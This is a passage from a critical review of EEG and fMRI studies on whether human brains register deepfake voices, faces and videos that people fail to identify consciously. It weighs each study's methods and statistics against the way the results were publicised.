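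The time-ordered test is fairer but too small to show much. Based on the published rates, only about 40 of its 1,510 windows were fake, or roughly ten seconds of speech. The classifier flagged 36% of these and 6.5% of the real ones. This is better than guessing, but always answering "real" would have been right about 97% of the time, more often than the classifier was. The button is another problem, because if the listener noticed a fake and prepared to press it, the EEG would contain signs of the coming movement. Salehi and colleagues do not report how often the listener pressed.

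In *Detection of AI-Generated Contents Based on Dyadic-Brain Neural Synchronization*, Hu, Fu and colleagues recorded EEG from 28 pairs of people who sat side by side and judged images, sounds and texts. A classifier then used the synchrony between each pair's brain rhythms to distinguish real material from AI-generated material. Half the audio clips were monologues and half were noises such as traffic or flowing water. Synchrony was higher for real audio than for AI audio in two frequency bands. The team reported an accuracy of 92.42% across all the material, but their results table gives 90.41% with a spread of 2.01, so the higher figure seems to be the average plus the spread.

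In every task, the six real items came before the six AI ones. Two minutes of rest followed each one-minute audio clip, so the real clips played about 18 minutes before the AI ones on average. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting whether people were fresh or tired. Cross-validation can't fix this, because the order is the same in the training and test data. The real and AI clips also had different content, which alone could change how closely two listeners' brain activity synchronized. Shuffling the order and using the same words in both voices would have removed both problems.

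### How a brain follows speech

Yang and colleagues avoided these problems by shuffling human and cloned speech, using the same sentences for both, and comparing the human recordings with two grades of clone. They made the better clones by fine-tuning GPT-SoVITS on each speaker's recording of *Little Red Riding Hood*, and the cruder ones by using the software without fine-tuning.

The team's main tool was the temporal response function, which relates the voltage at the scalp to the changing loudness of the speech. To measure loudness, they split each recording into 32 frequency bands between 50 and 8,000 Hz, roughly as the inner ear does, then tracked the strength of each band over time and averaged across the 32 bands. They converted both the resulting loudness curve and the EEG to 100 values per second.

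The method assumes that the voltage at an electrode is a weighted sum of the sound's loudness at different delays:

r(t) = Σ w(τ) s(t − τ) + noise

Here r(t) is the voltage at time t, s is the loudness, τ is the delay, and w(τ) is the weight at that delay. The curve formed by the weights is the temporal response function. If the weight is 2 at a delay of 50 milliseconds, −1 at 200 milliseconds, and 0 at all other delays, a short burst of sound one unit loud raises the voltage by two units after 50 milliseconds and lowers it by one unit after 200 milliseconds.

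To estimate the weights, the researchers line up copies of the loudness curve in a matrix S, with each copy shifted by a different delay. Yang and colleagues used delays from −300 to +600 milliseconds. The negative delays provide a baseline, because a brain cannot respond to a sound before hearing it. The weights are then

w = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹ Sᵀr

Without the term λI, this would be ordinary regression. Loudness changes slowly, so two copies of the loudness signal shifted by neighbouring delays are almost identical, and ordinary regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one. The constant λ penalises large weights, which keeps the curve stable. The team set λ to 100, estimated a curve for each sentence, and averaged the curves for each kind of speech.

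Next, they tested whether the curves differed between human speech, fine-tuned clones and cruder clones. Testing every electrode at every delay would produce many false alarms, so they looked for clusters of neighbouring electrodes and delays where the curves seemed to differ, and added up the differences within each cluster. Then they shuffled the labels within each listener 5,000 times to see how large a total chance alone would produce.

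### Twelve minutes of training

Each session had 297 trials, made up of 33 sentences from three speakers in three versions. The labelled recordings between the sessions were nine stories of about 90 seconds each. The second session used new sentences but the same speakers.

The temporal response functions differed only after training, in three clusters at delays of around 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds (p = .008, p < .001 and p = .002). Yang and colleagues suggest that the earliest cluster reflects the analysis of speech sounds and the latest reflects some form of higher-level integration. The delays are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it.

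Two other analyses found no difference between brain responses to the human and cloned voices in either session. One compared the overall strength of brain rhythms between 1 and 15 cycles per second, then within the narrower range where the human and cloned recordings differed acoustically. The other, the decoding analysis, stayed at about 50% accuracy.

These results are compatible with the difference in temporal response functions. The classifier used the EEG from around the end of each sentence, one moment at a time. Loudness at that point varies between sentences, so a change in how the brain follows loudness would raise the voltage for some sentences and lower it for others. A temporal response function accounts for the loudness of each sentence. Still, the finding depends on one analysis out of three, and nobody has repeated it with other voices.

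The listeners' answers also changed more than the paper's title suggests. The team calculated d′ for each grade of clone against human speech, and for human speech against both grades together:

| Comparison | d′ before training | d′ after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned clones | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Human speech against all clones | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Cruder clones | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The overall rise in sensitivity narrowly missed significance (p = .057). For the cruder clones alone, the rise was significant before correction for multiple comparisons (p = .024) but not after (p = .072). For human speech against all clones, the published statistics imply a likely change of between about zero and 0.31. The training might therefore have had no effect on sensitivity or nearly doubled it, so the title's claim that it "Does Not Improve Behavioral Discrimination" is too strong for these data.

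The uncertainty matters because the brain result may come largely from the same cruder clones. Yang and colleagues tested the three kinds of speech together and report no pairwise follow-up for the temporal response functions, so the result shows that at least two kinds differ but not which two. The cruder clones were acoustically furthest from human speech. If they also caused most of the brain difference, brain responses would have changed most for the voices on which listeners seemed to improve most, and the gap between what the brain registered and what people could say would be much smaller.

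### Did training cause the change?

Yang and colleagues tested whether the listeners' answers changed between sessions, but didn't test this for their brain responses. They found no significant difference between brain responses to the kinds of speech in the first session and a significant one in the second, and concluded that training had produced it. But a significant result in only the second session doesn't show that the difference grew. Suppose the difference is 1.5 units in the first session and 2.5 in the second, each with a standard error of 1. Only the second is significant, but the change is one unit with a standard error of about 1.4 if the two estimates are independent, which is well within what chance would produce. The proper test is whether the change between sessions is itself significant.

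Even if it did grow, the experiment can't show that training caused the growth, because it had no untrained group for comparison. By the second session, listeners had already judged 297 sentences, and this practice might have changed how they listened even without labels. They were also more tired. A control group could have heard the same nine stories without labels, or rested for 12 minutes. Any change beyond the control group's would be due to the labelled training.

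Another possible cause is that the second session used entirely new sentences. The paper does not mention giving half the listeners the two sets in the opposite order. If human and cloned speech happened to differ more in the second set, the temporal response functions could differ more as well. The team's acoustic analysis pooled both sets, so it can't rule this out. The experiment also can't show whether the learning would carry over to other voices, because the listeners trained on the same three speakers they heard in the tests. The researchers call for longer training and more control conditions, including unfamiliar voices.

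### Responses without a question

Brain responses can also differ when listeners have no reason to think about whether a voice is real. In *Human brains implicitly and rapidly distinguish AI from human voices*, an April 2026 preprint, listeners had to memorise speakers' names. They heard human speakers and AI clones say sentences in a confident or doubtful tone while electrodes recorded their EEG.

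A classifier could tell human from AI voices 176 milliseconds after the start of confident speech and 134 milliseconds after the start of doubtful speech. It took 1,366 milliseconds to tell confident from doubtful speech in AI voices and 2,066 milliseconds in human ones. This longer delay is expected, since the two tones became acoustically distinguishable only after about 90% of the utterance.

Tone of voice can hardly have caused a difference in brain response that appeared more than a second before the brain distinguished one tone from another. This matters because people often say they recognized an AI voice by how flat it sounded. The preprint goes further and infers that tone plays a smaller part in detecting deepfakes than listeners report. But a person who answers after a sentence ends has heard all of its intonation and can use it, whatever the brain registered at the beginning.

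Brain responses to human and AI voices could also differ this quickly because of any consistent difference between the two sets of recordings, such as background noise or the range of frequencies that the cloning software reproduces. In Lavan, Rinke and Scharinger's *The time course of person perception from voices in the brain* (2024), EEG could distinguish voice recordings from one another after only 66 milliseconds, which is earlier than the human–AI difference appeared. Its average accuracy peaked at 53.1%.

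The human and AI recordings in the preprint differed visibly in their high-frequency energy. The researchers tested whether recordings that differed more on a given acoustic measure also produced more different EEG patterns. High-frequency energy did not explain the brain response. A measure of how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies explained it better, starting at 228 milliseconds. The preprint calls the search for the responsible features inconclusive and recommends experiments that change one feature at a time.

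"Implicit" here means the listeners were attending to something else, but they may still have noticed that some voices were artificial. In other experiments with confident and doubtful speech, people readily heard the difference between human and artificial voices. *Prosodic cues strengthen human-AI voice boundaries* found that listeners do not easily take a speaker and their voice clone for the same person. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025), 40 native Chinese speakers rated 320 such utterances and scored the human voices significantly higher.

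The early difference in the preprint is compatible with the failed classification in Yang's experiment. For that analysis, Yang and colleagues aligned their recordings to the end of each sentence, assuming that listeners would have heard enough by then to decide. If the brain responds most distinctively to the first moments of an unfamiliar sound, this analysis could have missed the difference. The two experiments also used different clones, which could also explain the different results. Rerunning Yang's classifier from the start of each sentence could test the first explanation.

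### The headlines and the numbers

The University of Zurich announced the Roswandowitz results in 2024 in *Human Brains Can Tell Deepfake Voices from Real Ones*. The Star's *Human voice or deepfake?* (2024) added that people are not always conscious of the difference. Neuroscience News covered Yang's paper when it appeared in 2026, in an article titled *Deepfake Detection* and subtitled "Your Brain Hears the Difference Even When You Can't".

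| Study and participants | What listeners reported | What the brain measure showed |
|---|---|---|
| Neupane and colleagues, 20 people | Accepted 82% of genuine clips and 58% of imitations | No difference |
| Roswandowitz and colleagues, 25 people | Rated the copies less natural | Lower activity in nucleus accumbens, higher in auditory cortex |
| Skjegstad and Frühholz, 43 people | 56% of human and 50.5% of AI voices correct | Different responses |
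| Salehi and colleagues, 1 person | Not reported | F-measure of 0.97 with a random split, 0.19 in time order |
| Yang and colleagues, 30 people, before training | d′ of 0.27 to 0.51 | No difference in any of three analyses |
| The same 30 people after training | d′ of 0.34 to 0.76 | A difference in one of three analyses |
| *Human brains implicitly and rapidly distinguish AI from human voices* | Nobody asked whether the voices were real | Human and AI voices separable from 134 to 176 milliseconds |

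In Yang's first session, listeners distinguished human from cloned speech poorly but well beyond chance, while all three EEG analyses found no difference, which is almost the reverse of the headline. Neupane's study found the same pattern using blood-oxygen measurements. In the Zurich experiment, both the listeners' brain responses and their ratings differed between real and synthetic voices. Only the conference report found a brain difference in untrained listeners whose answers were near chance.

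More convincing imitations do not reliably produce smaller brain differences across these studies. Festvox and SPROCKET are both older than GPT-SoVITS, yet Neupane found no difference with Festvox and Roswandowitz found several with SPROCKET. The choice of instrument, the number of trials and the task probably matter at least as much as voice quality. A null result from one set of electrodes or optical fibres is therefore weak evidence of what the whole brain can register, and a positive result with one generator may not hold for a later one.

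The positive and null results all come from comparing real with synthetic voices across whole sets of trials. Neupane, Roswandowitz and Yang each mixed the clones that listeners accepted as human with the ones they caught. A brain response to the caught clones could create a difference in the average even if accepted clones produced the same response as human speech. Researchers could test this by comparing real and cloned voices only on trials where the listener answered "human". They could try it without running a new experiment, because Yang and colleagues have made their raw recordings public and their listeners mistook enough clones for people.

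## Do brains respond differently to synthetic photographs of faces that viewers accept as real?

In several experiments, brains responded differently on average to synthetic and real faces, but the differences were small, and the kind of face that produced the stronger response varied between experiments. As with voices, no team compared responses to photographs of real people with responses to only those synthetic faces that the same viewer took to be real. Universities publicised two of the experiments as evidence that the brain can detect fake faces, but in both, the researchers recorded brain activity from one group of volunteers and had a different group judge the faces.

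### Faces in a rapid stream

Moshel and colleagues at the University of Sydney started this line of research, using faces from StyleGAN, a GAN developed at NVIDIA. StyleGAN builds each face from a set of numbers, and a setting called truncation controls how far those numbers can differ from the average. Low settings produce clean, typical faces, while high settings produce more varied faces with more visible flaws. The team used 25 "realistic" fakes made at a setting of 0.5 and 25 "unrealistic" ones made at 1.0. Their 25 real faces came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the photographs NVIDIA had used to train the network, so the real and synthetic faces had much the same photographic style.

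Two hundred people recruited online judged the faces, in four groups of 50. Each person saw 25 real faces and 25 fakes of one kind, either all upright or all upside down. Each face appeared for a fifth of a second, and people had unlimited time to answer. They knew that half the faces were fake but had no guidance on how to spot them.

With upright faces, the judges had a d′ of 0.48 for unrealistic fakes and −0.17 for realistic ones. They accepted only 37% of the realistic fakes as real, and only 31% of the real photographs shown with them. Moshel and colleagues say that observers "could reliably spot the fakes", but these judges called about two-thirds of all the faces fake, and someone who did that at random would also catch about two-thirds of the fakes.

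The EEG recordings came from a separate group of 22 students, who watched for a red dot in streams of faces, cars and bedrooms. They learned only after the experiment that some of the pictures were fake. Each picture was visible for 33 milliseconds, and the pictures appeared at a rate of either five or 20 a second. At the slower rate, a classifier using the EEG could distinguish unrealistic fakes from photographs between about 100 and 370 milliseconds after a face appeared, with accuracy peaking at about 53%. For realistic fakes, it could do so only from about 170 to 240 milliseconds, with accuracy peaking at 52.1% near 200 milliseconds.

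### What upside-down faces and faster streams rule out

A classifier could reach 52% without any contribution from face perception. If StyleGAN's images were slightly smoother or brighter than photographs, they would produce slightly different activity in the visual cortex whatever they showed. To check this, the team also showed every picture upside down. Inversion preserves colours, contrast and fine texture, but it makes configural processing, the perception of how the eyes, nose and mouth fit together, much harder. A classifier that relied on brightness or texture should still work on inverted faces.

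With inverted faces, accuracy peaked at 53.9% for unrealistic fakes, slightly higher than with upright faces, but stayed at chance for realistic fakes. For the realistic fakes, a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by at least three to one. An overall difference in brightness, colour or sharpness is therefore unlikely to explain the result with upright realistic faces.

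Inversion is an imperfect control because it also moves each feature to a different part of the visual field. A flaw near the mouth falls where the forehead was, and scalp electrodes do not pick up activity from all parts of the visual cortex equally well. The effect is also only two percentage points, so a small reduction could make it disappear. Directly comparing accuracy on upright and inverted faces would be a stronger test than finding an effect in one case and none in the other.

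The faster stream showed 20 pictures a second, so each new picture interrupted the processing of the one before it after only 50 milliseconds. The earliest visual processing largely survives this, but slower processes, such as working out who a person might be, have little chance to develop. The classifier still distinguished upright realistic fakes from photographs with 51.8% accuracy, over almost the same period as before, so the signal does not depend on viewers having time to study or think about a face. When the faces were inverted in the faster stream, accuracy was at chance even for the unrealistic fakes.

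Moshel and colleagues conclude that the signal for realistic fakes comes from the rapid, practised processing that people apply to upright faces, and both controls fit that conclusion. But this processing may not be detecting that a face is fake. Low truncation makes realistic fakes more typical by design, and a system that compares faces with an average would also respond to typicality in a real person's face.

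### Why the classifier and the judges succeeded on different faces

Inverting the faces hardly affected the judges. Their d′ for realistic fakes was still below zero, so they still distinguished the two kinds of face, but with the labels swapped. The classifier could not distinguish them when inverted, so the judges were probably not relying on the signal it found.

The team also tested whether the classifier was more accurate on the individual faces that more judges had labelled correctly. We would expect this correlation if people's decisions draw on the same brain signal as the classifier. The team found it for upright unrealistic fakes, at around 170 milliseconds, but found none for realistic fakes.

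Moshel and colleagues suggest that the signal may be too weak to affect a decision, may not reach the brain areas that guide behaviour, or may stay outside awareness. For the last possibility, they cite prosopagnosia, a condition in which people cannot recognise faces. Some people with the condition have stronger bodily responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, although they cannot say which are familiar. But in those cases the bodily response and the wrong answer come from the same person, whereas the Sydney study took brain responses and answers from different people.

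Noise alone may explain it. Each student saw each picture 20 times at the slower speed. With accuracy near 50%, 20 attempts give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a large part of the variation in the classifier's accuracy between pictures is random. The same noise affects unrealistic fakes, but they probably differ more from each other, since some have glaring flaws. Greater variation makes a link easier to find.

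The judges' tendency to answer "fake" also makes a link harder to find. It raised their accuracy on every synthetic face and lowered it on every photograph, regardless of what the face looked like. The resulting gap in accuracy was 32 percentage points for the realistic set and 17 for the unrealistic set. If the team pooled fakes and photographs in this analysis, as their description suggests, the 32-point gap could easily have hidden a modest link.

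The publicity went well beyond these results. The University of Sydney's *your brain is better at busting deepfakes than you* (2022) suggested that security staff might wear EEG helmets that alert them to possible deepfakes. In it, Thomas Carlson, one of the researchers, said such helmets could have helped prevent frauds in Dubai and the UK in which criminals cloned a trusted person's voice. The experiment did not involve voices, and a helmet that was 52.1% accurate would be wrong about 479 of every 1,000 faces.

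### Longer looks at more faces

Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, gave their viewers much more time. At the University of Milano-Bicocca, they showed 220 photographs from the Flickr collection and 220 faces from StyleGAN2, the next version of the generator. Each face stayed on the screen for 800 milliseconds, followed by a pause of almost two seconds. The viewers had to press a button whenever a face had a bluish tint. The team recorded from 30 people with 128 electrodes and analysed data from 26.

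They measured five ERP components. In names like N170 and P300, the letter marks a negative or positive voltage and the number gives its rough timing in milliseconds. *Deepfake smiles matter less* (Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues, 2023) describes the N170 as a component over the lower back of the head that is particularly sensitive to faces. It describes the late positivity, a slow wave that follows several hundred milliseconds after the picture, as a sign of sustained evaluation. *Real and Deepfake Face Recognition* (Tarchi, Lanini and colleagues, 2023) describes the N250 as larger when a face repeats the one just before it, and links the P300 to attention and categorization. The Milan team uses the name PN400 for a later negative wave at the front of the head, which they take to reflect how appealing a face is.

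| Component | Where and when | Photographs | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| N170 | Lower back of the head, 170–210 ms | −1.71 µV | −1.22 µV |
| N250 | Front, 250–350 ms | −2.91 µV (men), −3.29 µV (women) | −3.36 µV (men), −3.38 µV (women) |
| P300 | Back and sides, 250–350 ms | 4.91 µV | 5.55 µV |
| PN400 | Front, 350–450 ms | −2.43 µV | −2.95 µV |
| Late positivity | Back and sides, 350–450 ms | 2.89 µV | 3.52 µV |

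Photographs produced a larger N170, while synthetic faces produced a larger P300, PN400 and late positivity. These four differences remained significant after correction for testing five components. The only effect on the N250 was a weaker response to photographs of men (p = .04), which would not have been significant after the same correction.

A single difference that began before 200 milliseconds and lasted until 450 could account for all four differences. A smaller N170 and a larger P300 both mean that the voltage at the back of the head was more positive for synthetic faces, by about 0.5 microvolts at first and 0.6 later. The team measured each electrode against the average across all electrodes, so a positive shift at the back must be matched by a negative shift elsewhere, such as at the front.

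A simple visual difference might be the cause, since the Milan team did not show inverted faces to test for one. They matched the two sets only roughly for expression, hair, glasses and background. For example, 87 of the 110 synthetic women had long hair, compared with 72 of the 110 real ones. Average brightness did not differ significantly between the sets (p = .1), but this does not show that it was equal.

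### Who accepted these faces as real?

The Milan judgments came from 25 other students, who correctly labelled 33% of the synthetic faces and 62% of the photographs, a d′ of about −0.13. The students were reluctant to answer "artificial", giving that answer for only 38% of the photographs and 33% of the synthetic faces. This reluctance accounts for most of the shortfall in the 33%, which Proverbio and Dosaikina describe as well below chance.

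Viewers in Milan and Sydney had almost the same sensitivity, and neither group could usefully tell synthetic faces from real ones. Their biases were opposite, with viewers in Milan accepting two-thirds of the synthetic faces as real and viewers in Sydney accepting about a third. The instructions may explain the difference in bias, since people in Sydney knew that half the faces were fake, while people in Milan knew nothing about the proportion.

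Another 25 students, who did not know that any of the faces were artificial, rated the synthetic faces as more attractive than the photographs (3.12 against 2.31 on a scale of 1 to 5) and more familiar (2.70 against 2.24). Proverbio and Dosaikina therefore interpret the larger P300 and late positivity as signs of familiarity, and the larger frontal waves as signs of aesthetic appeal.

This interpretation conflicts with the headline claim of the University of Milano-Bicocca's *Artificial faces*, that the brain "was not deceived". If invented faces produce a stronger response because they seem more familiar than photographs of real people, the response supports the same wrong answer that the judges gave.

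The gap in late positivity between synthetic faces and photographs was larger for men's faces (0.93 microvolts) than for women's (0.34). Judges recognised 29% of the synthetic men's faces as synthetic, compared with 37% of the women's, so the brain difference was larger for the group of fakes that people missed more often.

That result could come from how StyleGAN2 draws men and women rather than from hidden detection. The team found that the synthetic men had eyes further apart than real men's, and the synthetic women had eyes closer together than real women's, which makes the sexes look more alike. The brain responses to synthetic men and women were also nearly identical. A response to this similarity would be largest where the generator changed faces most, whether or not anyone's brain registered them as artificial. The researchers also acknowledge that, because they used separate groups,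 they could not test whether people with larger brain differences were better or worse at judging the faces.

### The anterior insula

In *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same people judged the faces and had their brains scanned. The fMRI analysis covered 59 adults aged 18 to 37 and 67 aged 60 to 89. Each person saw 40 photographed faces and 40 generated by StyleGAN2, all on a plain grey background. Each face appeared alone for three seconds, then for three more above a scale from "100% fake" to "100% real".

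The researchers expected synthetic faces to produce less activity in the anterior insula, the front of a fold of cortex deep behind the temple. Earlier work had linked this region to noticing important events, to uncertainty and to untrustworthy faces, so lower activity might mean that the brain had failed to detect something wrong.

Both age groups showed hyperrealism, rating synthetic faces as more real than photographs. On a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to +5 (certainly real), both groups gave photographs an average of just under 0.2. Younger adults gave synthetic faces an average of 0.43, and older adults gave them 1.28. The stronger bias in older adults is therefore specific to synthetic faces, since a general tendency to call pictures real would also have raised their ratings of photographs.

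The Florida team generated these faces with StyleGAN2 at a truncation setting of 1.0, the same setting that produced the Sydney team's "unrealistic" fakes. They generated far more faces than they needed and discarded the ones with obvious flaws. This selection by hand and the newer generator apparently explain why the faces looked more real than photographs, even at a setting known for poor fakes.

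As predicted, the anterior insula on both sides of the brain was less active for faces that a person rated as more real, and less active for synthetic faces than for photographs. The two effects overlapped in part of the region. A figure caption and a table title in the paper give the opposite direction for the second effect, apparently by mistake. Washburn and colleagues conclude that a weaker response in the insula helps to explain hyperrealism. In *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why*, the University of Florida told the public that the region "quiets down" when people analyse deepfakes.

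The insula response agreed with people's answers, so this finding does not show that the brain detects synthetic faces that viewers miss. Synthetic faces received higher ratings on average, and higher ratings went with lower activity. Insula activity would therefore be lower for synthetic faces even if it reflected only the viewer's opinion of each face.

The team tested ratings and image type in separate analyses. Including both in a single analysis of the existing data would show whether a photograph and a synthetic face with the same rating still produce different activity in the insula. If they do, the insula carries information about the faces that the ratings don't capture. If not, its activity reflects the same explicit detection that the ratings measure.

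Cause and effect are also unclear. The analysis covered all six seconds of each trial, including the time people spent choosing a rating. The insula might be producing a feeling of suspicion that lowers the rating, as the researchers propose, or responding to a doubt that arose elsewhere.

The insula also doesn't account for the effect of age. The bias was more than four times as large in older adults, but neither insula effect differed significantly between the age groups. Washburn and colleagues suggest that the insula may become less sensitive with age, so that a larger difference in perceived realness doesn't produce a larger response. They also point to visual areas at the back of the brain and to the fusiform gyrus, a strip on its underside that responds strongly to faces. These areas were *more* active for synthetic faces than for photographs, especially in younger adults, which may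 have helped the younger group avoid being fooled.

### The opposite result in visual cortex

*Neural Signatures of Real and AI-Generated Face Perception* (Dixon, DiCostanzo and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in May, reported the reverse: early visual regions on the underside of the brain responded more strongly to real photographs than to synthetic faces. At the University of Delaware, adults aged 18 to 35 were scanned with fMRI as they judged faces from StyleGAN3 and photographs from its training set. Their judgments were at chance.

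Of these experiments, this one fits the question best, because the same people who showed the brain difference could not tell the faces apart. It is also the hardest to assess, since the published account, a short abstract for an undergraduate poster, gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference.

The Milan recordings suggest one way the Delaware and Florida results could both be right. Proverbio and Dosaikina used software to estimate where in the brain the scalp voltages they recorded came from. Temporal regions that included the fusiform gyrus appeared more active for photographs between 170 and 210 milliseconds, but from 250 milliseconds temporal regions appeared more active for synthetic faces. fMRI adds up activity over several seconds, so either phase could dominate, depending on how long people look and what they are doing. This is only a guess, because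 the Milan team present their estimates as descriptive and the two fMRI experiments also used different generators.

The same estimates do little to support the insula finding. Between 250 and 350 milliseconds, a source in the right insula appeared only for photographs of men, which is roughly what the Florida result would predict. But between 350 and 450 milliseconds, the right insula appeared more active for synthetic faces of both sexes. Scalp electrodes locate deep sources poorly, so both estimates are weak evidence.

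### Fakes that viewers caught, and a classifier that mixed its materials

Researchers often cite Tarchi's experiment alongside these, but its viewers mostly did not accept the fakes as real. Twenty-three volunteers looked at 60 greyscale faces for ten seconds each and then said whether each was real or synthetic. Each synthetic face was a blend of four of the real photographs. Volunteers labelled 76% of each kind correctly, a d′ of about 1.4. Proverbio and Dosaikina nonetheless describe these faces as difficult to distinguish.

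Tarchi and colleagues found that the N250 peaked earlier for real faces over two areas of the scalp, and that the P300 was larger for real faces over the left front of the head. They tested the size and timing of five components in four areas, a total of 40 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these would be significant by chance, and they found three. They corrected for multiple testing when comparing emotions but do not describe a correction for these comparisons.

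This team sorted its recordings by answer but did not compare fakes accepted as real with genuine photographs accepted as real. Only 141 usable recordings, about six per person, were of fakes that a volunteer had called real, which is far too few for a reliable ERP.

The paired-brain experiment by Hu and colleagues, which reached about 90% accuracy, is even weaker evidence about faces. Its picture task had 12 sets of 20 images, and half the sets showed objects and scenes instead of people. As with the sounds, the real sets all came first, so the classifier may have picked up changes over the session. The real faces came from a single research database and the synthetic ones from a commercial service, so the two may have differed consistently in style. People gave one answer for each set of 20, so it is unknown which individual images they accepted as real.

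Two viewers' brain rhythms between 13 and 30 cycles per second were more synchronized when they viewed AI-generated pictures than when they viewed real ones. For text and sound, synchrony was higher for real material. Hu and colleagues speculate that AI images may resemble the brain's own visual representations and so produce stronger responses, but they did not test this.

### Where the studies agree and disagree

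| Study and people recorded | Who judged the faces | Result of the judgments | Brain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshel and colleagues, 22 | 200 other people | d′ of −0.17 for realistic fakes | Separable at 170–240 ms, upright faces only |
| Proverbio and Dosaikina, 26 | 25 other people | d′ of about −0.13 | N170 larger for photographs, later waves larger for synthetic faces |
| Washburn and colleagues, 126 | The same people | Synthetic faces rated more real | Insula more active for photographs, occipital and fusiform areas for synthetic faces |
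| Dixon and colleagues, number not given | The same people | Chance | Early visual areas more active for photographs |
| Tarchi and colleagues, 23 | The same people | d′ of about 1.4 | N250 earlier and left frontal P300 larger for photographs |
| Hu and colleagues, 28 pairs | The same people, one answer per 20 images | Not comparable | Synchrony higher for AI images |

The studies agree best on timing. The Sydney and Milan studies both found a difference at around 170 to 210 milliseconds, when the brain is processing the arrangement of a face. The Sydney classifier fell back to chance by about 240 milliseconds, while the Milan differences continued to 450. The rapid streams in Sydney may have cut off later processing, but unrealistic fakes stayed distinguishable until 370 milliseconds in those same streams, so the speed did not remove every late difference.

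The studies agree much less on which faces produce the stronger response. Decoding can't resolve this, because a classifier's accuracy shows that two responses differ but not which is stronger. The late positivity was larger for synthetic faces in Milan, but larger for real faces in Wheatley's experiment with dolls. Tarchi found a larger left frontal P300 for photographs, while the Milan team found a larger posterior P300 for synthetic faces, though the two teams measured different parts of the scalp.

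Brain responses may not rise or fall steadily with how realistic a face looks. Chen, Stephani and colleagues (2024), in *Realness of face images can be decoded from non-linear modulation of EEG*, showed ten people faces at six levels of realism, from a simple cartoon to a photograph. Responses were strongest to the least and most realistic faces and weaker to those in between. A fake could therefore produce more or less activity than a photograph, depending on how realistic it is.

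*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes a related argument that "AI-generated" describes how an image was made, which reveals very little about how a viewer will see it. If so, research teams that choose their synthetic faces differently should expect different brain responses, even if the faces come from the same generator.

The generator may matter even more. The Sydney, Milan, Florida and Delaware experiments all used versions of StyleGAN, whose faces tend to be more typical than real ones. In the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, which found no hyperrealism with Adobe Firefly, people rated the synthetic faces as slightly more distinctive than the photographs. If the brain differences come from StyleGAN's typical-looking faces, they could shrink or reverse with faces from diffusion models, which none of the four teams tested.

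## Do brain signals or eye movements give away deepfake videos?

On present evidence, neither brain signals nor eye movements reliably reveal deepfake videos. Two experiments recorded EEG and gaze while people watched real and fake clips. One team reported that both signals distinguish deepfakes from real clips, but its EEG classifier was barely better than guessing. The other team reported that neither signal does, but its EEG measures also failed to distinguish celebrities from look-alikes, whom viewers almost never confused.

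### A search for flaws

*The eyes know it* (Gupta, Chugh and colleagues, 2020) introduced FakeET, a database of gaze and EEG recordings from 40 people, most of them students. Each person watched 100 clips of 20 seconds, half of them fake, and said after each one whether it was real or fake. The clips came from a Google collection of deepfakes featuring paid actors.

Viewers made more fixations on the real clips than on the deepfakes, returned more often to places they had already looked at, and moved their eyes farther in total. Their gaze was also more scattered, but the average length of a fixation hardly differed. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people explore a real scene in search of flaws, but concentrate on the face once they suspect it is fake.

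The team then tested whether gaze or EEG could help a machine detect fakes, and measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. A classifier scores each clip on how likely it is to be fake. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible cut-off for answering "fake", and the area under it is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real clip. Suppose two fakes score 0.7 and 0.4, and two real clips score 0.6 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in three of the four fake-real pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

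A neural network given whole video frames had an AUC of 0.49. The AUC rose to 0.54 when the researchers blacked out everything except the areas viewers had looked at, and to 0.62 when they instead cropped each frame to the face. The viewers' gaze may have helped mainly by locating the face, which ordinary face-detection software can do better.

For the EEG, the team used a 14-electrode headset sold mainly for gaming and got usable recordings from 30 people. They trained six kinds of classifier on the recordings from the first ten seconds of each clip. The best had an AUC of 0.55, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.18 if the scores for real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width. Its accuracy was 52%. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 56% of the time, but with an AUC of only 0.5. The classifier could do better than this on AUC and worse on accuracy because accuracy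 depends on a single cut-off.

Even 0.55 may overstate the classifier's performance. Several people watched each clip, and the paper does not mention keeping all recordings of the same clip together in either the training data or the test data. The classifier could therefore have learned how brains respond to the cuts and movements in particular clips. The significance test also treated 100 runs on the same recordings as independent, which makes a small advantage look more certain than it is.

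Gupta and colleagues also describe an error-related negativity, a brief dip in voltage that appears when people notice a mistake. They saw one at three electrodes towards the front of the head about 1.3 seconds after the fake clips began, but not after the real ones. They attribute the delay to opening shots that take about a second to introduce the person. They report no statistical test of the difference between fake and real clips. Such a brief response would also show up in an average only if viewers noticed something wrong at nearly the same moment in many different clips.

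According to the paper's text, the EEG recordings came from clips that viewers had labelled correctly, although its counts of usable recordings are inconsistent. If the text is right, neither the dip nor the classifier can show that the brain detects fakes that the viewer misses.

### "Is this Barack Obama?"

In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people 104 silent clips, each about 13 seconds long. Viewers first watched a video introducing a person, then said after each clip whether the speaker was that person. They were not asked whether the clips were fake, but the researchers counted "yes" as accepting a clip as authentic and "no" as rejecting it. Nitesh Saxena, a member of the team, had also worked on Neupane's studies of phishing and imitated voices.

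Most of the clips showed, or appeared to show, film stars, politicians and other people the viewers already knew. Some showed three unnamed actors whom viewers knew only from the introduction. The rest were genuine footage of look-alikes of Tom Cruise, Barack Obama or Donald Trump.

Despite the paper's title, these viewers could tell deepfakes from genuine footage fairly well. They accepted 29.6% of the deepfakes and 86.7% of the genuine clips shown with them, a d′ of about 1.6. Overall, they were right about 80.8% of the clips. They accepted 26.7% of the clips the paper calls manipulated, but that figure includes the look-alikes, whom they accepted only 7.7% of the time.
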